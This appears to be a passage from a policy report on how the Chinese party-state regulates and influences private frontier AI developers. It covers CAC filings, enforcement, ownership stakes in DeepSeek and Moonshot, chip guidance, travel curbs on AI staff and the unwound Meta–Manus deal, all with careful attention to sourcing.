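The CAC listed 346 filed services at the end of March 2025 and 748 at the end of that year. MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) puts the year's additions at 446 filings and 330 registrations, and growth then sped up.

| Date | Services filed | Apps and functions registered |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
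| 30 April 2026 | 868 | 530 |
| 30 June 2026 | 988 | 598 |
| 31 August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| 31 October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The June figures come from TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案*, the August figures from Yicai's *国家网信办：7月至8月新增124款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026), and the newest from the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026), published on 20 November. Filings rose from about 37 a month in 2025 to about 50 a month in the first ten months of 2026. Registrations rose faster, from 68 in May and June to 224 in September and October. Part of that increase may come from an enforcement campaign, begun in April, against companies that had skipped the procedure.

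The totals count services rather than models or companies, as ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados en* (2026) points out, so they do not show how many developers are near the frontier. They also count only successful filings, and the notices don't include how many applications the CAC turned down, how many companies gave up, or how often an official asked for changes first. A long list could result from a light check or from a strict one that companies have learned to pass. It does show that many products have reached the market despite the filing requirement.

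### Enforcement after launch

After filing, a developer must still stop illegal output, retrain the model to correct it and report the matter to the authorities under the Measures. Inspectors can ask about training data, labelling rules and how the algorithm works, and the developer must give them technical help. If the developer refuses to correct a fault, or the case is serious, the authorities can order it to suspend the service.

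Most recorded enforcement has concerned content and paperwork. *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展*, a legal review published on Mondaq, reports that penalties across China in 2025 were mainly for failing to control content and failing to file or register. In June 2025, for example, Shanghai's regulators summoned the operator of Zhumengdao, a companion app whose virtual characters had produced vulgar material. In the first phase of the larger April 2026 campaign, the authorities dealt with more than 14,000 websites, apps and agents and removed over 6 million pieces of unlawful information, according to the Mondaq filing guide. The number of products is more than ten times the number of filed services, so most of them probably belonged to small operators rather than frontier developers.

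The most serious reported case involving frontier developers followed Anthropic's accusation on 10 September 2026 that seven Chinese companies had distilled its Claude models. The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported later that month, citing people with knowledge of the matter, that the CAC was investigating two of the seven, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*, which summarises that report, says officials visited both companies' offices and interviewed senior executives and staff. The officials feared that customers' prompts, passed on to Claude, had exposed military, police or corporate information to the US.

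All of this rests on one news report with unnamed sources. Stan (2026), in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named*, wrote on 22 September that her publication had not verified the report, that neither company had commented publicly, and that the CAC had not decided on a penalty. The investigation probably took place, since the reporters gave specific details and the CAC has an obvious reason to act, but its result is unknown. Anthropic, which made the underlying accusation, competes with both companies.

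If the report is right, the CAC seems to have worried less about companies copying a foreign model than about Chinese data leaving the country. Regulators summoned all seven companies but concentrated on Moonshot and DeepSeek because Anthropic's report said that both had forwarded live customer conversations. Yet Anthropic attributed about 151 million of some 190 million exchanges to Alibaba, against 23 million for Moonshot and 12 million for DeepSeek. A penalty might discourage companies from relaying real users' prompts, but they could still query Claude with prompts they had written themselves. The CAC also seems able to get officials into a leading developer's offices within two weeks of a complaint, so it could act quickly if it ever wanted to enforce a limit on training.

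### New rules in 2025 and 2026

Chinese authorities have added several instruments since the Interim Measures, and they differ a good deal in legal force.

| Instrument | Status | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Labelling measures | Binding since 1 September 2025 | Visible and hidden labels on AI-generated content |
| AI article in the Cybersecurity Law | Adopted 28 October 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 | State support for AI, ethics, and monitoring of risk |
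| AI ethics review measures | Draft of August 2025 | Review of some research and development |
| Guidelines on AI agents | Issued 8 May 2026 as policy guidance | Development and use of agents |
| Measures on human-like services | Binding since July 2026 | Services that simulate human interaction |
| Export catalogue revision | Draft of 16 October 2026 | Transfer of AI technology abroad |
| AI law | Not yet passed | Not settled |

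The Cybersecurity Law ranks highest because the national legislature passed it, but its AI article requires little of developers. The article commits the state to supporting AI development and strengthening ethics rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision, but it sets no limits on models. It mainly provides a legal basis for later, more detailed rules.

The ethics draft matters more for restraint because it covers research before any launch. MIIT and other ministries published it for comment in August 2025. According to the 2025 review on Mondaq, it listed activities that would need a second review by outside experts after a first one, including research on systems that merge humans with machines, systems that steer public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems. The ministries could revise the list as needed. Read broadly, "highly autonomous decision-making" might include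 an AI system that designs and runs experiments on other AI systems. But the draft was not binding, and an ethics review is much weaker than a limit on how far a project may go.

Human-like services, such as companion chatbots, have their own binding measures. Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a law firm's monthly digest, lists them among the rules that took effect in July 2026. That month, *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots* reported that two of the largest platforms had withdrawn such services, and the CAC's latest notice records the first filing of one. The rules evidently can change what companies sell, but the products they affect are companions and characters, which have little to do with frontier AI.

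The May guidelines on agents set a direction but lack the force of the Interim Measures. A developer offering an agent to the public still has to file or register under the 2023 rules. In June the market regulator held a press conference on standards for connecting agents to one another, according to another issue of the same digest, Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026).

China has no general AI law. According to Merits & Tree, in July 2026 the NDRC called for faster work on one and a Politburo meeting called for a better system of AI governance. Neither set a date for passing the law or committed to covering frontier training in it. The law would be a natural place for a legal limit on training if Beijing wanted one. But the call for speed came from a planning body rather than a regulator, so a law with strict limits is far from certain.

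### Whether the rules already amount to restraint

A Chinese official could reply to American calls for a slowdown that Chinese developers already hold back, since none may launch a chatbot without a security assessment. This argument has some merit. The CAC can suspend a service that breaks the rules, and if American companies had to wait two months for a government review before each launch, many people would say it slowed them down.

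The filing requirement can delay a model's public release, but the developer's own researchers can use the model throughout the wait. Article 6 of the Measures encourages innovation in algorithms, chips and computing infrastructure. Because filing is a legal condition on doing business and developers have little say over the delay, a launch slowed by filing isn't evidence of company restraint.

Training compute is the clearest gap. None of these binding rules caps the operations in a training run or the chips a company may use, or requires a developer to notify anyone before training starts. The closest thing is the 10²⁶ threshold in the October draft, which applies only to exports, so a developer could exceed it tenfold without applying for a licence if the model stayed in China.

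Internal use is almost as free. Article 2 exempts it by name, so AI-run research, in which models write code and run experiments for their successors, needs no filing as long as the work stays inside the company. Data protection and trade-secret law restrict what staff may type into a model, but not how capable the model is. The technical standard requires a service provider to separate the environment where it trains a model from the one where the public uses it. This protects against leaks and unauthorised access, but does not stop a company from using a finished model to help train the next.

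Changes after release are only partly regulated. Article 17 provides for amending a filing, and the standard requires a company to assess safety again after an important update. But the company does that assessment itself and decides which updates count as important, at least until an inspector asks. The CAC's notice for September and October 2026 records a change to one filing, out of more than 1,100 on the list at the end of August. The notice doesn't include details of the change, and some amendments may be administrative. Qian found that one registry entry can cover several versions of a model, so a much stronger successor might reach the public without appearing as a new filing.

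Other duties after release depend on incidents rather than on what a model can do. An emergency guide that TC260 published in September 2025, described in Mondaq's 2025 review, tells providers to report serious incidents immediately in certain cases, including when five occur within 24 hours or one affects more than 10,000 users. Its examples of serious incidents are grave violations of socialist core values and large data leaks. TC260's AI Safety Governance Framework covers loss of human control, but it gives the CAC no new power to stop a model.

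Open-weight release is the only area where the state has recently added a step. The Interim Measures do not cover services offered only to users outside mainland China, so for years developers could publish weights abroad with little formal process. On 23 October 2026, a week after the export draft appeared, an outlet run by the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open-source release and overseas licensing, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记*. MiniMax confirmed that it had registered some recent and forthcoming models with the commerce ministry. The export draft covers 23 AI technologies, including agents and computing clusters.

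According to UDN's *DeepSeek和MiniMax 完成AI模型出海登記*, the ministries had consulted leading companies beforehand, and lawyers quoted in a state outlet saw several of the companies' concerns reflected in the text. The outlet also stressed that the ministry had left much uncontrolled. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered while the new controls were still a draft, and both then published their models. For now, registration gives Beijing a record of which models leave the country and a point at which it could later refuse one.

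## Ownership, money, chips and party influence inside private AI companies

No published rule governs whether a Chinese company may train a larger model, so any influence the party-state has over that decision must come through less formal means. Officials can hold shares in a developer, finance it, buy from it, meet its founder or tell it which chips to avoid. Between 2020 and 2022 they also showed that they can stop a private company outright. Some of these methods affect training decisions much more directly than others.

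### What the share registers contain

State money is easy to miss in Chinese corporate records. A city finance bureau usually invests in a fund, which invests in a partnership, and the start-up's register lists only the partnership. WireScreen therefore traced each shareholder of the five leading start-ups back to its ultimate owners and multiplied the stakes at each step. For example, a bureau that owns 20% of a fund that owns 10% of a start-up has a look-through interest of 2%.

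Moonshot's Beijing company has thirteen direct shareholders: the founder Yang Zhilin with 51.8%, a Tencent vehicle, and various funds, partnerships and individuals. None of them is a government body, but WireScreen traced the ownership behind them and found eighteen government bodies that together own 18.1%. The national pension reserve has the most, 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau with 2.7% and the central agency for state-owned enterprises with 1.3%. The city of Yangzhou has about 1%, and most of the others have 0.6% or less.

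Those eighteen holdings are not a single block of votes. A fund's manager normally votes its shares, so a pension reserve several layers up has no direct say in Moonshot's next model. The eighteen also include offices of cities with different interests. Even if they all acted together, Yang could outvote them in the Beijing company.

| Company | Who controls it | Government bodies' share |
|---|---|---|
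| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng, with 81.6% | 0.28% |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin, with 51.8% | 18.1% |
| Zhipu | Eight shareholders acting together, with 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie, with 72.1% of votes at listing | No figure |
| StepFun | New register pending | Shanghai state investors joined in January 2026; no percentage yet |

These figures date from 6 August 2026, and most are WireScreen's calculations. Most of the five companies began with a holding company in a place such as the Cayman Islands, whose shareholders do not appear in Chinese filings. Yang's share of the whole Moonshot group may therefore differ from his share of the Beijing company. MiniMax is the exception because its parent is listed. WireScreen also warns that control can differ from ownership because of board seats, weighted votes and nominees.

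The offshore layer is now disappearing. Under pressure from regulators, StepFun dismantled its offshore structure in April 2026, and Moonshot is reportedly considering the same before a Hong Kong listing. This makes it easier for officials to act against the group, because the parent company is then Chinese.

### DeepSeek's June round and the state's vote

For years Liang Wenfeng funded DeepSeek from his hedge fund and turned outside investors away. He accepted outside investment in 2026, partly to pay for computing capacity and partly to improve employees' benefits, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*. The first round closed in mid-June and raised about 51 billion yuan ($7.4 billion). Early reports named the state's chip fund as the lead investor, but Liang invested the most, according to Jiang and Chen's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding secures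 Liang Wenfeng’s grip*. He put in about 20 billion yuan of his own money, while Tencent put in 10 billion and the battery maker CATL put in 5 billion.

Under the deal's unusual terms, investors had to buy into a partnership that Liang manages, and they got no votes and could not sell for five years. The only exception was the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund (the national AI fund), a state fund that bought shares in DeepSeek itself, with voting rights and the freedom to sell. The Information first reported these terms, citing unnamed sources, and Reuters said in *China's DeepSeek closes over US$7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* that it could not verify them.

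Later filings support much of the account. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) describes a July registry entry that lists the national AI fund as a direct shareholder with about 0.28%, while Tencent, CATL and the others appear only as investors in a partnership that holds 8.52%. The register does not record voting rights or lock-ups. But under Chinese company law, direct shareholders vote in proportion to their capital unless the company's articles provide otherwise, so the reported vote is consistent with the filing.

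What could the fund do with it? ciw.news' *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* argues that the state now has direct governance over DeepSeek's model roadmap, licensing and international deals. The shareholdings do not support that. In November DeepSeek registered a second round, and the new register, as listed in 川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026), has five shareholders:

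- a partnership that Liang controls, with 49.70%
- Liang himself, with 25.60%
- the partnership for second-round investors, with 17.27%
- the partnership for first-round investors, with 7.04%
- the national AI fund, with 0.39%

Liang owns 99% of the firm that runs both investor partnerships, so if the reported terms are right, he controls about 99.6% of the votes at DeepSeek. The fund cannot pass or block a resolution unless a private agreement gives it a veto, and no such agreement is publicly known. The "seat" that ciw.news attributes to the fund also has no documented source.

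Even a stake this small has uses. A direct shareholder can attend meetings and inspect minutes and accounts, which would give the fund an earlier and better view of DeepSeek's spending than the public gets. It can also sell its shares when it likes. The stake gives officials a regular reason to talk to the company, and a request from a state shareholder carries more weight than 0.39% of the votes would suggest, because other parts of the state can penalize a company that refuses. The stake doesn't give the state the power to start or stop training, but it could make it easier for officials to ask the company to do so.

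Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, offers a different explanation in The Wire China. She compares the Chinese state to a large digital platform that draws companies in with subsidies, sets rules for how they interact and makes it hard for them to leave. She argues that the national AI fund, which started in early 2025 with 60 billion yuan from the third state chip fund, invested in DeepSeek to coordinate the company's models with Chinese hardware. The better DeepSeek's models run on Huawei's chips, the more developers will buy those chips. This motive is plausible, but the timing makes it hard to attribute the coordination to the stake. DeepSeek released V4, the model it adapted to Huawei's chips, in April, two months before the fund invested, and Zhang describes the cooperation as already under way.

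DeepSeek's second funding round brought in far more state money but added hardly any state voting power. State investors supplied about 27% of its 105.5 billion yuan, against 2% of the first round, according to figures from The Information relayed by 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*. That is about 28 billion yuan and gives state investors an economic interest of nearly 5% in the company. China Mobile's investment arm alone now has an indirect interest of about 1.3%, more than three times the national AI fund's, but it holds this through a partnership and has no vote, as 郑 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The national AI fund also bought more shares, raising its direct stake from 0.28% to 0.39%. If it paid the same price as everyone else, it spent about 980 million yuan, roughly what it had paid in June.

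Liang's economic share fell to about 67%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek 新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026), but his share of the votes hardly changed. In May he told investors that DeepSeek cared only about what would make its models more intelligent, a source told Jiang and Chen. Other shareholders therefore could not use their votes to make DeepSeek pause against his wishes, and pressure to do so would have to come from outside the company's shareholders.

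### Golden shares, Party committees and the intelligence law

A golden share is a small stake, usually 1%, that a state-linked investor buys in a company with special rights, often a board seat and a say over content. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment list board seats for state entities among the tools of the 2020 to 2022 campaign. The best-known case is ByteDance. In 2021 a firm owned by three state bodies, one of them a fund linked to the CAC, bought 1% of ByteDance's main Beijing subsidiary and appointed one of its three directors. A state-linked investor took a similar stake in an Alibaba media unit in early 2023.

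A state-appointed director with one vote in three can object and report back, and the other directors would be unwise to ignore him on censorship. But the known golden shares are in subsidiaries with media businesses, where the state cares mainly about what users see. No public evidence links ByteDance's state-appointed director to decisions about training Doubao. DeepSeek's state shareholder has a stake similar in size to a golden share, but the fund paid a market price, has no reported special rights, and comes from the chip industry rather than from the censors.

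Party committees are far more common. The Party's constitution calls for a Party organisation wherever three or more members work, and company law requires companies to provide the conditions for one. In a state-owned enterprise, the committee discusses major decisions before the board does. In a private company, its formal role is narrower. It organises the members and guides the company in following Party policy and the law. That role can grow under pressure. In April 2018, after regulators ordered ByteDance to close its popular joke app, Neihan Duanzi, the founder Zhang Yiming publicly apologised and promised to strengthen Party building and hire thousands more content reviewers.

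It is hard to tell how much a Party committee matters in a laboratory. WireScreen counts seven Party members on a February 2025 list of 52 prominent people in Chinese AI. Only one of the seven is a chief executive, and the others are officials and laboratory directors. Membership is not always public, so the real number may be higher, and a company can have an active committee even if its founder does not belong to it. A committee could pass on an instruction to slow down and report whether managers followed it, but there is no public case of one stopping a training run or asking for a bigger one.

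The National Intelligence Law of 2017 is the means of control that foreign governments cite most. It requires organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work, which is Remler's first premise, and to keep secret what they learn about that work. An agency could plausibly use it to demand users' data, a model's weights or an engineer's help. But because the law is about intelligence work, it would be an odd way to tell a company how large a model to build. No one has published a case of its use against an AI developer, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't been used, because the law requires secrecy.

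The law may matter more for verifying a pause than for ordering one. Chinese intelligence agencies could find out what a developer was training even if the developer didn't want to tell them. This would help foreign partners only if Beijing shared the information.

Leaders also deal with founders in person. Liang and Alibaba's Jack Ma both attended Xi Jinping's meeting with private entrepreneurs in February 2025. Such a meeting gives a founder status, access and some protection from lower-ranking officials, but it also makes disappointing Xi riskier. While Beijing wants its companies to catch up, founders probably leave believing they should train more, though leaders could also use this personal contact to quietly ask them to slow down.

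### Money and customers

Training costs so much that whoever finances a developer can influence its pace, and the party-state has become a larger financier as other investors have left. Foreign investors took part in 54.8% of Chinese venture deals by value in 2018 but only roughly 20% in 2023, according to Wang's *Why China's AI Bubble Is Also Industrial Policy*. She attributes the fall to US-China tension, and American rules on outbound investment then sped it up. Over a similar period, government-linked investors went from fewer than ten AI deals a year to more than 140 in 2025, according to PitchBook figures cited in *DeepSeek and China's AI boom are increasingly powered by state money* (Lazarus, 2026).

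Beijing has since begun to restrict American investment too. Lazarus reports that in late April 2026 the state planners quietly told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance not to take American capital without clearance, after Meta's purchase of the start-up Manus alarmed officials. Moonshot was then raising $1 billion. A start-up that needs permission to take foreign money depends more on domestic investors, which are more often state-owned.

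If state investors withdrew and other investors followed, a loss-making company that needs a new funding round every year would have to cut its training plans. ByteDance, which has large revenues of its own, would hardly be affected, and DeepSeek has 156 billion yuan from two rounds to spend. The pressure would therefore fall on the companies with the least computing power, but a pause agreement would need the leading companies to take part. No one has reported state investors using their money to restrict training, and they have instead been funding growth.

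State customers are numerous but have limited influence over developers. According to the Carnegie Endowment paper, local governments and state-owned enterprises hurried to adopt DeepSeek's models after R1 appeared, many of them despite heavy debts. But DeepSeek publishes its weights, so a city can run the model on its own machines without paying the company, which would lose little if the city stopped. A developer that sells closed models and consulting to government offices would lose more if those customers left.

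Subsidised computing could give the state more influence over AI companies. RAND's *Full Stack* (2025) describes a National Integrated Computing Network that is meant to pool the capacity of public and private data centres. If frontier developers trained on this network, its operators would see every large training run and could refuse one. For now, the main spenders on computing are private groups such as Alibaba and ByteDance, which have tens of billions of dollars of their own. RAND also calls the state's allocation of AI chips inefficient, so companies that can choose may prefer to avoid it.

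### Guidance on chips

The state has come closest to directing how companies train their models through its guidance on chips. Officials mostly give this guidance orally or in private, and the public learns of it from the press. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. In July the CAC had summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in another of its chips, the H20. Beijing wanted to create demand for Chinese chips, chiefly Huawei's, but a company that follows the guidance has less computing power for its next model, at least for a while.

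DeepSeek's delayed R2 model may be an example. In August 2025 the Financial Times, citing people familiar with the matter, reported that officials had encouraged DeepSeek to train R2 on Huawei's Ascend chips. After repeated technical problems, the company returned to Nvidia chips for training and used Huawei's to run the finished model. Analysts at the Carnegie Endowment offered a simpler explanation: DeepSeek may not have had enough high-end chips. Both explanations can be true, since a company short of Nvidia chips has more reason to try Huawei's. DeepSeek has not confirmed either. If the Financial Times report is right, Beijing accidentally slowed a frontier model while trying to promote domestic hardware, and observers abroad could have mistaken the delay for caution.

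Guidance on chips would also be the most practical way to carry out a deliberate slowdown, because a limit on purchases applies to every developer and requires no inspection of their research. It would take time to work, though, because companies could keep training on chips they already own or on chips rented abroad.

### The campaign of 2020 to 2022

The strongest evidence that Beijing can stop a private company comes from the campaign against large technology firms. Ant's listing was halted two days before trading was due to begin. In July 2021 the CAC ordered app stores to remove Didi's ride-hailing app, and the company could not sign up new users again until January 2023, after paying a fine of about $1.2 billion. The tutoring industry lost the right to profit from school subjects. No company in these cases continued in open defiance.

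The campaign is only a partial precedent for a training halt. It shows that officials have power over companies, but it is much weaker evidence that they would be willing to stop frontier training. They stopped a share sale, an app and an industry, all of which were publicly visible, and left research alone. The Party was also confident about Chinese AI in those years, so strict rules seemed unlikely to hold it back, whereas an order to stop frontier training would do so deliberately.

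A stock market listing gives the state a particularly good opportunity to apply pressure, and DeepSeek is approaching one. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？* (刘, 2026) reports market talk that the company plans to submit a prospectus for Shanghai's Star Market by the end of 2026 and to list in 2027. Until trading starts, a regulator could delay the sale with little explanation. Liang could decide to stay private, but his investors expect an exit and his employees hold options.

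The loosening that followed suggests the campaign hurt the economy. Economic growth fell from 8.4% in 2021 to 3.1% in 2022, youth unemployment reached 21.3% in June 2023, and foreign investment turned negative that year. Investment in Chinese AI peaked at $23.3 billion in 2021 and has settled at $10 billion to $11 billion a year since 2024, according to PitchBook. The campaign does not explain all of this. Zero-COVID lockdowns, the property slump and American restrictions on investment came in the same years, and ChatGPT gave Beijing another reason to be more lenient with its AI developers.

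The leadership's behaviour is better evidence of how it judged the campaign's cost. A new procedure required ministries to assess how a proposed regulation would affect the economy, and business confidence in particular, before issuing it. By February 2025 Jack Ma, whose company had been the campaign's first target, was sitting in Xi's audience. So Beijing can impose a costly restriction quickly but may not maintain it for many years once growth weakens.

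### Where founders and cities resist

DeepSeek's fundraising is the clearest sign that a founder with money can set terms even for the state. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), which relies on unnamed people close to the deal, reports that the company screened its investors and that those who asked for better conditions were told there was no room to negotiate. One state investor stayed out of the second round because its own rules barred it from joining the partnership, and DeepSeek did not change the structure to suit it. The state firms that joined accepted the same non-voting units as a venture fund.

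杨 describes DeepSeek turning down a backer that several fund managers wanted to bring in. But the provincial officials in the earlier reports that the Carnegie Endowment cites were also vetting investors, so a rejection could have come from either DeepSeek or the officials. Refusing the state's money or terms is also much safer than refusing its orders, so we cannot infer from Liang's independence as a shareholder how he would respond to an instruction from the Party.

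Companies also still want Nvidia's chips. According to the account 杨 relays, DeepSeek doubled the size of its second round partway through, partly because top Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive. It budgeted for Nvidia even though it by then had a model that ran on Huawei's hardware, a state shareholder whose fund exists to build up the domestic supply chain, and years of official advice to buy Chinese. Guidance on chips evidently leaves companies some room, either because officials grant exceptions or because they know how far Huawei's chips still lag.

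Local governments complicate any form of control that depends on the state acting as one. Provinces and cities already compete for AI developers, and Liaoning province aims to build a 100-billion-yuan AI industry by 2027. Many local governments now own stakes in the companies. Shanghai's state investors have money in StepFun and would lose out if it stopped training for a year while DeepSeek, in Hangzhou, continued. A city in that position has good reason to help its own developer get chips, power and money, and to be slow to report it if Beijing ever ordered all developers to stop.

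## Travel limits on AI staff and the cancelled sale of Manus

A founder like Liang Wenfeng can turn away state investors, but he may need an official's permission to travel abroad. Since early 2025, according to press reports, Chinese authorities have gone from advising the heads of private AI companies against some trips to requiring approval for such trips. They also reversed the sale of Manus, a start-up whose founders had already moved it out of China.

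### From advice to an approval list

The first reports of travel limits came in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek released R1. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI jewel Deepseek reportedly restricts employee travel amid AI security concerns*, insiders said that DeepSeek employees who worked on AI models had to hand in their passports and could no longer travel freely. DeepSeek had about 130 staff at the time, and the number affected is unknown. It is also unclear whether the authorities wanted the passports or the company did, perhaps for fear of losing its engineers to foreign rivals.

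Earlier that month, The Wall Street Journal had reported that Chinese authorities were advising leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid traveling to the United States and its allies unless absolutely necessary. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, officials feared that experts would leak sensitive information, that American companies would buy valuable technology, or that foreign governments would detain executives as a bargaining chip. There was a precedent for such a detention, as Canada had arrested Huawei's finance chief at the request of the United States in 2018. The travel guidance was still only advice, which people could ignore at some risk to their standing with officials.

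In May 2026 Bloomberg reported stricter limits, in an article that The Straits Times also ran as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. Certain people at private firms such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, including founders, researchers and executives, now needed approval from the authorities before any trip abroad. Previously, some private-sector engineers had to report their travel plans but did not necessarily need permission.

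On 28 September, Bloomberg reported that Beijing had extended the approval requirement to relatives. According to The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026), the spouses and children of certain AI and chip executives now need approval even for short trips. Government departments had already notified several people and planned to add more over time. Bloomberg's sources did not know whether the rule covered the families of everyone on the original list.

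For years Beijing has restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent university researchers and executives of state firms, and has similarly restricted their families. State-owned enterprises hold their senior executives' passports. Outlook India's *Why China Is Tightening Exit Rules For Citizens Travelling Abroad* cites a Reuters report that civil servants and staff of state-linked firms came under stricter limits on private trips in 2023. Unlike most of these people, engineers at Alibaba and DeepSeek do not work for the state.

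The selection method is also new. Officials reportedly add people to the list based on how important they consider each person to the country, not just on seniority or employer. An engineer in her twenties who can keep a very large training run stable could therefore be on the list while the company's finance director is not.

The sourcing for all of this is thin. Both Bloomberg reports rely on anonymous people, and neither cites a published rule that creates the list. MIIT did not answer Bloomberg's questions for either report, and DeepSeek and Alibaba did not answer in May. Other newspapers, including Business Standard, reprinted the September report, but reprints add no confirmation. The list probably exists, because two detailed reports four months apart agree and the measures match what the state already does to other groups. Its size is unknown.

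Some retellings go further than the evidence. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* describes top researchers surrendering their passports to employers and possible controls on several thousand people, whereas Bloomberg's May report was about approval before travel and described the scope as unclear. The Next Web also dates the DeepSeek passport story to 2026, although it broke a year earlier.

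### The sale of Manus

Manus is an AI agent, software that carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports on its own. Its maker, Butterfly Effect, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. It launched Manus in March 2025, and that summer it rebranded Manus as a Singapore company and laid off staff in China, according to *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). On 29 December Meta, the American owner of Facebook, bought the start-up, by then a Singaporean company on paper, for more than $2 billion.

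Chinese authorities opened an investigation soon afterwards. In March 2026 the Financial Times reported that they had barred two of the co-founders from leaving China during the review, according to Herald Business' *China tightens exit rules to curb technology and talent outflows*. The two sides discussed concessions, including the founders' departure, but in April the NDRC ordered the parties to cancel the deal. Officials cited national security without giving specific reasons.

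According to The Decoder's *Meta scrambles to unwind Manus deal as Beijing's deadline looms*, which draws on The Wall Street Journal, Beijing gave Meta several weeks to restore all the Chinese assets and remove any transferred data and technology from its systems, and threatened penalties if it failed. The order was hard to carry out because Meta had already built the technology into its systems, and investors such as the American firm Benchmark had already received their money. Several Asian investors, including Tencent, planned to cooperate.

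Meta maintained that the purchase "complied fully with applicable law" (*Manus splits from Meta after China orders reversal of $2bn deal*, 2026), but it obeyed the order. In June it cut Manus off from its data systems and told staff to wind the product down, while the founders looked for $1 billion to buy the company back (Stan, 2026, *Meta cuts Manus off from data systems, begins unwinding deal*). In July, *Tencent in talks to become Manus’ largest shareholder* (Dina, 2026) reported that Chinese backers were preparing to take Meta's place. On 11 August Manus announced that it was independent again and warned some users that it would delete anything they had generated since the day of the sale.

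Manus did well financially from the split with Meta. On 8 October its parent announced that it had raised more than $500 million in a round led by Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, with existing investors including Tencent also taking part, according to The Standard's *Manus raises more than US$500 million after Meta exit* (2026). Earlier press reports, which the company has not confirmed, valued it at $4 billion, twice what Meta had agreed to pay.

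Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026) reports that the two co-founders also appeared at a product launch in Singapore in September, so by then they could evidently travel again, at least with permission. The timing fits a ban meant to stop them from leaving until the deal was undone, though no official has publicly confirmed that the ban existed.

The case weakens the idea that a Chinese developer could escape party-state control by registering elsewhere. Registering in Singapore did not protect Manus while two of its founders were in China. Beijing decided who could own Manus and where its technology could go, but there is no report that it told the company what to build. Within weeks of resuming independent operations, Manus released a major update and a new app for making personal agents. It also began assembling teams to develop products for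 the Chinese market, after what Yu (2026), in *Manus returns to China's AI agent race with US$500 million reset*, calls a failed attempt to seize opportunities outside China.

### Exit bans under the new regulation

On 31 July 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, published Order 841, a regulation on leaving and entering the country that took effect on 15 September. According to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), Article 4 allows the commerce ministry and other central departments to bar a citizen from leaving if the person has broken rules on export control, technology trade or similar matters and the breach may endanger industrial or technological security.

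The immigration administration told Global Times that the order adds no controls on ordinary citizens (*New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities*, 2026). In the same article, an unnamed police university professor argued that other countries also restrict travel on security grounds, noting that the US State Department can refuse a passport to someone whose activities abroad would seriously damage national security. The comparison is reasonable for Article 4, which concerns what a person has done, but it doesn't fit the reported approval list, which depends on who the person is.

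The lawyers Song and Guan (2026) also read the order narrowly. They write that it creates no new general approval regime, and that authorities may not stop people from leaving solely because of their occupation or employer. On that reading, the order cannot be the legal basis for the list, and it applies even less to the relatives on the list. The immigration administration's reassurance covers the published order, so it neither confirms nor denies that the list exists.

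Reports of passports, approvals and exit bans describe three separate controls, which work differently:

| | Employer holds the passport | Approval before each trip | Exit ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The company, perhaps on official advice | Authorities that the reports do not name | Central departments such as the commerce ministry |
| Reason | Work on AI models | Judged importance to the country | A breach of technology rules that may endanger security |
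| Published rule | None known | None known | 2013 exit and entry law and Order 841 |
| Duration | Not reported | Not reported | No fixed limit for technology breaches |
| AI case | DeepSeek staff, March 2025 | Alibaba and DeepSeek, from 2026 | Two Manus co-founders, reported March 2026 |

The reported Manus ban came before Order 841, but Song and Guan point out that the 2013 law already contained a basis for exit restrictions. The new order explicitly links such restrictions to technology. It also normally requires written notice of the reasons and the means of appeal, but the authorities can withhold notice when there is a risk to national security, so a researcher could first learn of a ban at the airport.

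Article 4 could reach much further than its two conditions suggest. The National Law Review's *China Links Export Controls to Exit Bans* (2026) notes that the authorities have issued no implementing rules and that the text does not define when a breach endangers security. Song and Guan tell companies to look closely at the relocation of core teams, employees who join overseas competitors, and changes of control that move technology abroad. Manus had relocated and then sold itself to an American company. According to The Straits Times, the export controls that the commerce ministry drafted in October would treat deploying a covered model overseas as an export. An engineer who installed such a model on foreign servers without a licence could then face an exit ban.

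### Strategic assets, with research left alone

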